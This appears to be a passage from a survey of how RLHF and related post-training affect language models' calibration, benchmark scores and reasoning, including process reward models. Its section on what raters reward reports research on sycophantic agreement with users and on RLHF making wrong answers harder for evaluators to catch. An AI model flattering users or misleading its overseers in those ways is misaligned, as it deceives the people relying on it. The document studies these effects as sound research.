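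The final model, OpenForecaster8B, was also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On 302 new questions about events between May and August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on general tests unrelated to forecasting, including MMLU-Pro, on which Hu and colleagues had found that ordinary post-training made models badly overconfident.

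### Changing the algorithm

Even with a good reward, the training algorithm can make a model's forecasts worse. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes forecasts overconfident.

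Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening and a group contains two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. With the Brier reward, 0.9 does better by 0.03 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it doesn't. On average, the forecast of 0.9 loses:

0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.17 = −0.01

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The large penalty for being overconfident now counts no more than the small gain, and 0.9 comes out ahead:

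0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6

Training then pushes the model towards 0.9, and later towards 1. Larger groups soften the effect but don't remove it.

Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the log probability the model assigned to the actual result. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. Without that division, the error was 0.04, and two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, did equally well. Accuracy was 67 or 68 per cent with every method.

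Forecasting studies found the same fault. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, standard GRPO produced 39.3 per cent of its forecasts within ten percentage points of 0 or 100, compared with 7.9 per cent for a modified version that leaves out the division. The modified version sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both. Ye and colleagues compared the two versions under both Brier and logarithmic rewards. The division made the probabilities steadily worse, but the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often as without it.

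### Reinforcement learning or its target

These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning need not make a model a worse predictor. Forecasts improve when the reward favours accurate probabilities and the algorithm doesn't distort it. With the logarithmic reward, reinforcement learning has the same target as a base model's training, since log loss is also lowest when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't train the model to report its uncertainty, and a reward for pleasing answers may train it to hide that uncertainty. Any harm to prediction depends mainly on what developers reward, and partly on details of the algorithm such as GRPO's division.

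This doesn't prove that preference rewards caused the losses in the studies of human behaviour. Turtel and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues started from models that had already been through post-training. They show that reinforcement learning can improve such a model's forecasts, but not whether it then forecasts better than the original base model could have. The forecasting models also state their probabilities after writing out their reasoning, whereas Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues took probabilities directly from the model's next-token distribution. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model on people's preferences and another on a reward for predicting people's choices, then test both on experiments like those in Psych-201.

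### Models against human forecasters

Language models have become very good forecasters even with post-training. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments combined an ordinary commercial model with software that gathers evidence, apparently without special training in forecasting.

The main comparison of models with people is ForecastBench, which includes forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's earlier analysis, *How well can large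 language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected parity for late 2026.

A finding that the systems are "indistinguishable" from superforecasters does not show that they are equally accurate. The test for Cassi AI gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence of a difference, but the values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real human lead more plausible. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

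Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses this frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute concedes the point. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also objected that in April superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions too.

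However, forecasters may owe much of their success on market questions to the current market price, which ForecastBench gives them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found that none had reliably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Afifi and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with a Brier reward and compared it with four commercial models on 265 Polymarket questions that the crowd had not effectively settled. When the models couldn't see the market price, the trained model came first with a Brier score of 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time, while the crowd scored 0.189. The training did reduce the model's expected calibration error, from 0.185 to 0.128. When the models could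 see the price, all of them moved their forecasts towards it and none reliably beat it.

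## Test scores and conversational polish

When OpenAI tested InstructGPT in 2022, its contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Yet the small model did much worse on standard tests. Given a few worked examples, it scored 58.3 out of 100 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, where GPT-3 scored 69.8. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues, it chose the right ending 55.9 per cent of the time, against 79.1 per cent for GPT-3. A claim that RLHF "improved" a model could therefore mean that people preferred its answers or that its test scores rose, and one can happen without the other.

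### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues ran the same tests on four versions of the largest model: GPT-3, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one with RLHF, and one with RLHF that also kept training on ordinary text. The table gives their scores when the prompt included worked examples. DROP is a reading test that often requires some arithmetic, and the translation score measures how closely the output matches a human translation.

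| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing ordinary text into RLHF training recovered all of the lost score on SQuAD and HellaSwag, and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. Without them, RLHF lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the extra text raised it only to 15.2.

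Reinforcement learning seems to have caused most of the decline on SQuAD and translation. The decline on HellaSwag was already present after SFT, as was most of the decline on DROP without worked examples, where the SFT model scored 15.8. This attribution is rough because the SFT model in the table was trained on the demonstrations 16 times, whereas reinforcement learning started from a version trained on them twice, with some ordinary text mixed in.

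A stronger KL penalty could not replace the ordinary text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply and the reading scores still didn't recover. This is expected, because the penalty doesn't apply to documents.

Part of the drop in benchmark scores after RLHF may come from a change of style. SQuAD and DROP give partial credit for words that overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model writes "The second-largest group was 25 to 44", only half of its words match (ignoring "the"), so a correct answer scores 67 instead of 100. A model that has learned to answer people in sentences will lose marks this way even if it reads as well as before, and readers can't tell from the scores how much of the drop comes from style and how much from worse reading.

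### Larger models

A few weeks after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the tax disappeared in large models. They compared models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, before and after RLHF, averaging accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. The small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better when the prompt had no worked examples, and stayed about level when it had some. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the one exception to the gains. They called these gains "alignment bonuses" and warned that safety research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

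This experiment is better evidence about preference training than most because it had no SFT stage. The only other step was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt always preceded the conversation. If a few worked examples were enough for the base model to catch up, it already had the ability, which suggests that RLHF mainly taught it to recognise what a question without examples required. RLHF on ordinary conversations also made models that could already write code better at programming problems, and Bai and colleagues similarly presumed that these models had become better at following instructions in general.

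Size can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3 is more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model, and its largest version lost the most from RLHF. With worked examples, RLHF without ordinary text mixed into training lowered the SQuAD score by 10.8 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10.0 for the 6-billion one and 17.8 for the 175-billion one. The choice of tests probably matters more. Most of Anthropic's were multiple-choice, where a change in writing style does little harm, whereas InstructGPT lost most on tests that required it to write a short answer or a translation. InstructGPT also lost points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test that both teams used, but that loss came with SFT, a step Anthropic skipped.

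A higher test score also did not mean that prediction had improved throughout. Anthropic's seven tests included LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Li and colleagues later found that on this test, RLHF mostly disturbed the large Llama 2 model's ranking of the alternatives. A score that counts only first guesses would miss most of that damage.

The most quoted comparison is OpenAI's for GPT-4, published in 2023. OpenAI gave the model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability". The same training had visibly damaged the model's calibration.

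Individual exams moved much more than the average:

| Exam | Base GPT-4 | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |

Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, but no single change is strong evidence. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so its 12-point gain is three more right answers, and the fall in microeconomics is four more wrong answers out of 30. The mathematics results are also inconsistent. The AMC 12 score rose, but scores on calculus, the SAT mathematics section and the easier AMC 10 all fell.

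The exams also suited the base model. Every prompt contained worked examples with explanations, so a model that only continues text could follow the pattern. OpenAI did not compare the models on essays and other free answers, because it thought its method would favour the model that could follow instructions. The result is good evidence that RLHF in 2023 neither added nor removed much knowledge, but weak evidence about the reasoning that developers now train with long written solutions and rewards for right answers.

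### Scores at each stage

More recent evidence comes from open recipes, whose developers publish scores after each training stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that earlier open models such as Tülu 2 and Zephyr did well on some tests and in comparisons of chat quality, but lagged on mathematics problems and on following precise instructions.

*Olmo 3* reports scores for four models, each tested after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after reinforcement learning. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models don't. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition math problems, and AIME is much harder. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

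| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Think 7B | MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Think 7B | AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Think 32B | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Think 32B | AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| Instruct 7B | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
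| Instruct 7B | AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Instruct 32B | MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Instruct 32B | AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

After SFT, preference training added about 5 points on AIME to the Think models and 13 to 15 to the Instruct models. On MATH, it added 12 to 15 points to the Instruct models but barely changed the Think models, which already scored near the maximum (the smaller one lost 2 points). Repeated runs of the same model typically differed by about half a point on the 2024 AIME and a little over a point on AlpacaEval, so most of these changes are too large to be run-to-run noise.

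The Instruct gains look less impressive given that some of what DPO and reinforcement learning added was probably ability the model had shown earlier, when it was allowed to reason at length. The developers started from the Think model's SFT stage, which scored 57.6 on AIME at 7 billion parameters. Further SFT on short, direct answers then lowered the score to 7.2, before DPO and reinforcement learning began.

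This "preference training" relied very little on human preferences. For the Think models, the developers took each preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two. They had found that training their model further to imitate Qwen3 32B made it worse, but that the same answers became useful when paired with bad ones. DPO learns from the difference between the answers in a pair, so it can improve a model's reasoning even when the preferred answer is no better than what the model could already write.

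The Instruct data also included pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The first attempts to use such pairs brought no gains, even with a stronger judge and newer models than in earlier Olmo recipes. The mathematics scores therefore support using DPO to teach reasoning if the pairs differ in reasoning quality, but they don't show that training on what people like would do the same.

In three of the four models, the chat score peaked after DPO and then fell during reinforcement learning, while the AIME score kept rising. The largest Instruct model gained 35 points on AIME in that last stage and lost 10 on AlpacaEval. The fall is surprising because the rewards weren't limited to checkable answers, and about a fifth of the Think models' prompts in this stage were general chat, with a language model scoring the responses for quality. DPO slightly lowered the Think models' scores for following precise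 instructions, but reinforcement learning then raised them well above their starting point. In three of the four models, DPO improved scores on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and reinforcement learning then reversed most or all of the gain.

*Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT, so some of the benefit of preference training may appear only in the next stage's scores.

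### When the base model scores higher

In some recent comparisons, base models do better even on reasoning. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested eight base models and their post-trained versions, from 600 million to a trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was right. Without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the post-trained version solved 58.2 per cent. The base version of Kimi K2, the largest model, solved 98.9 per cent and its post-trained version 67.6 per cent. Base models also scored higher in six of the eight comparisons on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations.

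Munjal and colleagues gave both kinds of model 20 attempts at each problem but sampled them differently. They forced each of a base model's attempts to start with a different token, which produces varied solutions. They sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 0.05, at which nearly every attempt comes out the same. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each fresh attempt, 20 independent attempts give it a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7²⁰), while 20 copies of one attempt leave the chance at 30 per cent. The post-trained models also had to put their reasoning and answer into a strict data format, whereas a second language model picked the answers out of the base models' free text.

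With eight worked examples in the prompt, the post-trained Llama's score rose from 58.2 to 91.5 per cent, compared with 95.4 for its base model. The model could therefore already do the arithmetic, and the lower score must come largely from the prompt, the format or the sampling. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work and make no claim about which part of post-training is responsible.

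There are other reasons for caution. On 500 problems from MATH, one automatic grader put the base version of Qwen3-14B 10.8 points ahead, while another put it 0.8 ahead, because they interpreted mathematical notation differently. In the MedCalc results, the base versions of two unrelated models with 3 billion parameters have identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error. The results still support the weaker but useful finding that large base models can solve most of these problems if sampled widely enough. On the harder set, small models did gain from post-training, with Llama's 3-billion-parameter version rising from 29.0 to 67.2 per cent.

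A test can also badly underrate a base model. In *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 5.1 per cent, mainly because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Qwen3-8B's base model scored 61.1 per cent, close to the post-trained version's 63.6, and in one setting the base model scored higher, 83.1 to 60.3. *LiveFact* suggests that Qwen's pretraining text already contained a lot of structured reasoning.

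That is plausible, and it makes all such comparisons harder to interpret. Developers now include instructions and worked reasoning in the last phases of pretraining. When the Olmo team did this, the 7-billion-parameter base model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 before any post-training. Today's base models have therefore learned from some of the same material as the post-trained models they are compared with.

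### What raters reward

If preference training can raise chat scores without raising test scores, people's judgements must favour some qualities other than being right. Developers choose some of these qualities themselves. When Ouyang and colleagues collected the comparisons that trained InstructGPT's reward model, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. They reversed the order only for the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and didn't focus on honesty because they thought other methods would teach it better than human feedback alone.

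The most familiar bias is towards long answers. Olmo's developers found that the usual ways of building preference data often favour wordy answers, so they adjusted the Instruct models' data to encourage short ones. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who evaluated InstructGPT to mark down long, rambling answers, but the model still sometimes gave a long, hedging reply to a simple question.

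People also like to be agreed with. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above one that corrected it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

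A model may learn from RLHF to make its mistakes harder to notice. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. After RLHF, people believed the models more often, even though the models weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. The researchers used an ordinary RLHF pipeline and didn't train the models to deceive.

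The time limit matters because people who can run the program or reread the passage are more likely to catch the error, and then the reward would favour correct answers. But contractors who rate thousands of answers also work under time pressure, and the problems people most want help with are often ones they can't check quickly.

### Confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced a bias toward high stated confidence to the reward model. They first tested two models before and after preference training, using multiple-choice questions about common sense and asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. The models used a fairly wide range of ratings before the training and mostly high ones after it.

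They then took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. When the two answers in a pair were identical apart from this number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had high confidence and the good one had low confidence, the reward models scored the bad one higher far more often than they did without the numbers.

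The experiment isolates the effect of confidence, but the added line is artificial. Preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so the reward models had probably learned to reward assured language in general and applied this to the numbers. The experiment doesn't measure how much human raters share that preference.

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to training. The first further trains the reward model on four copies of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both the good and the bad answer. In the notation used earlier for the reward model's loss, it minimises

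loss = − average of [ log σ( r(good, high) − r(good, low) ) + log σ( r(bad, low) − r(bad, high) ) ]

The reward model thus learns to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

The second change leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during reinforcement learning. The program removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

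reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If an answer scores 1 above the average, full confidence adds 1 to the reward and zero confidence subtracts 1. If it scores 1 below the average, the signs reverse.

Neither method requires the right answer, so both are easy to add to an existing pipeline. But they train the model to state high confidence when the reward model scores its answer highly, whether or not the answer is true. Another weakness of the second formula is that it is linear in s, so the highest expected reward always comes from stating a confidence of 0 or 1, even when the answer is uncertain. By contrast, the Brier term that Damani and colleagues use gives the highest expected reward for stating the true probability.

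Both changes nevertheless reduced overconfidence. The table gives accuracy, calibration error (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) for Llama 3 8B when it answered the common-sense test directly.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary RLHF, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
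| Retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Corrected score | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

ECE improves greatly, with almost no loss of accuracy. But neither change raised AUROC above its level after SFT, which means the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. On this test, then, the model had mostly learned to be less confident in all its answers. This still helps people who take its stated confidence at face value, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

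In the table, ordinary RLHF lowered Llama's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues summarise their results by saying that it worsens calibration. On this test, calibration got worse only when the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model's bias could affect the rewards.

Removing the bias reduced the model's false confidence with little harm to its conversation, at least on MT-Bench, where a language model marks answers out of ten. Llama scored 7.34 after SFT and 8.00 after ordinary RLHF. It scored 8.05 with the retrained reward model and 7.87 with the corrected score.

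### Usefulness and truth

Defenders of RLHF argue that polish matters because a correct answer is of little use if nobody can follow it, and that standard tests cover a small part of what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI and found that 45.6 per cent asked for a piece of writing and 11.2 per cent for ideas. Only 3.5 per cent asked for classification, and 2.6 per cent asked questions about a supplied text, as in SQuAD.

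OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tests rewritten as instructions. When contractors compared each model with the SFT model, they chose the FLAN version 29.8 per cent of the time, the T0 version 26.8 per cent and InstructGPT 73.4 per cent. This suggests that test-like tasks are a poor stand-in for usefulness.

Part of InstructGPT's appeal was that it could follow requests without worked examples. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included such examples. Sparing users the work of writing them is useful, even though it adds no knowledge to the model.

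The best evidence for RLHF comes from tests of truthfulness. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Another test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows the share of answers that were both true and informative.

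| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 18.6% | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

Reinforcement learning brought most of the gain, even though the contractors had put helpfulness first in the comparisons used to determine the reward. The test includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, but the gains were as large on the others. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, and that the effect grew with model size.

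The wording of the prompt greatly affects the scores. When Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 85.2 per cent of the largest SFT model's answers were true, but only 20.6 per cent were both true and informative. A model can avoid falsehood by declining to answer. The same instruction reduced the share of true and informative answers from 68.9 to 31.5 per cent for the largest model trained by RLHF with ordinary text.

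Training on ordinary text repaired the reading and translation scores but lowered truthfulness at every model size. A likely reason is that ordinary text contains the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, so training on it makes the model more likely to repeat them.

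## Process reward models as judges of finished solutions

People who rate whole answers under time pressure can easily miss a wrong line in the middle of a good-looking solution. A process reward model (PRM) is meant to catch such errors by scoring every step. The best-known evidence for this approach is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI first released in May 2023. In that study the PRM only chose among finished solutions and was not used to train the model that wrote them.

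### From step labels to a score

To get training data, Lightman and colleagues had a model write solutions to competition problems with one step per line. People read each solution from the top and marked each step as positive (correct and moves the solution forward), neutral (correct but adds little) or negative (wrong or unreasonable). The labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

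Steps after an error are hard to judge. If a solution takes 7 × 8 to be 54, the subtraction on the next line may be done correctly and still give a wrong result. Labeling steps only up to the first error also makes for a fairer comparison with an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns from one label per solution. Both models learn that every step of a correct solution is right and that a wrong solution contains an error, but only the PRM learns where the first error is.

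The PRM is itself a language model. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict a label after each step, using the same log loss that trains a base model on text. When it reads a new solution, the probability it gives to a positive or neutral label after step i is that step's score, pᵢ. The score for the whole solution is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each pᵢ is the probability that step i is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the pᵢ is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Best-of-N selection returns the solution with the highest product.

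Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. Twelve steps at 0.97 each give 0.97¹² = 0.694, while five steps at 0.93 each give 0.93⁵ = 0.696. The shorter solution scores slightly higher, although each of its steps is more doubtful. This is correct if the probabilities are accurate, because a longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. But if a PRM gives only 0.97 to steps that are obviously right, a solution will score lower for showing its working in full.

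The main alternative is to score a solution by its weakest step. The twelve-step solution would then win, by 0.97 to 0.93. However, this rule ignores how doubts add up over several steps. Suppose one solution has five steps at 0.7, and another has one step at 0.6 and four that are certain. The first scores higher under the weakest-step rule, but it has only a 17 per cent chance of being right throughout, compared with 60 per cent for the second. In practice, the choice of rule made little difference to Lightman and colleagues' results. Selecting solutions by the product gave correct answers to 78.2 per cent of their 500 test problems, and selecting by the weakest step gave 77.6 per cent, a difference of three problems.

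### The PRM800K experiment

The model that wrote the solutions started as the base version of GPT-4, before any RLHF. Lightman and colleagues trained it further on mathematical text, then on some of its own correct solutions to teach it to write one step per line.

The researchers accepted only labellers who agreed with them on at least three-quarters of 30 trial questions. The labellers produced about 800,000 usable labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI published these labels as PRM800K. Most of the solutions were wrong. The researchers retrained the PRM several times during labelling, and each time sent the labellers the wrong solutions that it rated most highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

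The GPT-4 model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems from MATH, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing one. The PRM's choice had the right final answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, the ORM's for 72.4 per cent, and a majority vote, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model, for 69.6 per cent. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the number rose, while the PRM's did not, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM overrates. Gao and colleagues had measured the same kind of over-optimisation with preference rewards.

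The two reward models had learned from different solutions, however. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large, while the PRM's consisted mostly of solutions chosen to expose its mistakes. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less compute in pretraining. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

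- a label for each step up to the first error, from the large PRM
- one label for the whole solution, also from the large PRM, which counted as right only if every step passed
- one label for the whole solution, from a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked better than those from the answer check, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The PRM's advantage therefore came partly from labels that rejected such solutions and partly from labels that showed where the error was. Lightman and colleagues argue that location matters most on hard problems, because nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error, so marking the whole solution wrong gives the ORM little information. They also estimated that labelling convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as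 efficient as labelling randomly chosen ones.

The researchers tested the large reward models on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
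| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, but it beat the ORM on the AMC by only three or four questions. On the three AP exams, the ORM did worse than a simple vote.

### Better selection from the same model

Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the PRM's scores. The PRM chose only solutions that the model could already write, sometimes very rarely. On one trigonometry problem, only about 0.1 per cent of the model's attempts were correct, or roughly two in 1,860, and the PRM still picked out a correct one.

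The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce much better solutions than its typical attempt, and that scoring steps is an effective way to find them. It doesn't show whether training on those scores would improve the model's reasoning. The figure of 78.2 per cent also doesn't measure valid reasoning, because the researchers graded the chosen solutions by their final answers.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), was less careful. It described a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which readers could easily take to mean the model that wrote the solutions. It also reported a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning a gain in ability instead of a loss. OpenAI argued that step labels are safer than rewarding results alone, because they reward reasoning that people endorse,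 and that they also lead to more right answers.

Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of building a reward model and found that the one they considered safer, which used labels for each step, was also better at choosing correct answers. They did not measure whether step labels made any model safer or more honest. They also did not train the generator with either reward model, so the experiment does not show whether such training would improve or weaken its abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

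*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum essay, argues more broadly that some safety methods also make models more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which companies adopted because it made their models more useful. It also cites OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence for step rewards, but the safety result it quotes doesn't show that step rewards were responsible.

Several commenters objected to the term. One argued that RLHF still sacrifices some capability, because a model rewarded only for helpfulness would probably be more capable than one also rewarded for harmlessness. Another said the right comparison is with what the same money could have achieved if spent purely on capabilities. A third said that even if safety research made AI more useful on average, a safe version of a very powerful system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. The essayists replied that some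 safety methods might be the cheapest way to improve certain abilities.

The objection about money applies to PRM800K because its step labels required a large paid workforce, whereas a program can check final answers for almost nothing. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels work better for the same number of solutions, but they did not show that step labels work better for the same budget.

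### Step labels without people

The expense led other researchers to automate the labelling. In *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a language model finished each solution eight times from each step. A step counted as good if at least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer. An alternative "soft" label recorded the share of continuations that reached it.

Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from school mathematics problems by hand. With four continuations per step, the automatic labels were 86 per cent accurate, but adding more continuations lowered the accuracy. A step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of reaching it from a wrong step, the chance that the step is labelled correct after N continuations is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34 per cent for four continuations and 57 per cent for eight. On hard problems,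 correct steps can be labelled wrong. If the model succeeds only one time in twenty from a correct step, there is a 66 per cent chance that all eight continuations fail.

The labels were still useful. When the PRM chose from 256 solutions to each problem by a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, it got 44.5 per cent of the 500 MATH problems right, compared with 40.4 per cent for an ORM and 39.4 per cent for a majority vote. With two other models, its lead over the ORM was about 2 points. It also did better than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their larger dataset and to a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and those of open models.

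*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that uses binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution with less computation. It starts in the middle of the solution and generates continuations from there. If any of them succeeds, the first error is presumably in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first. Repeating this finds the error in a 16-step solution in about four rounds instead of 16. The method also stores the continuations in a tree and reuses them, giving priority to wrong answers that started from promising steps.

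Luo and colleagues collected 1.5 million labels this way. When they weighted votes by the PRM's scores, Gemini Pro's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51 to 69.4 per cent. Voting alone would probably have produced some of that gain.

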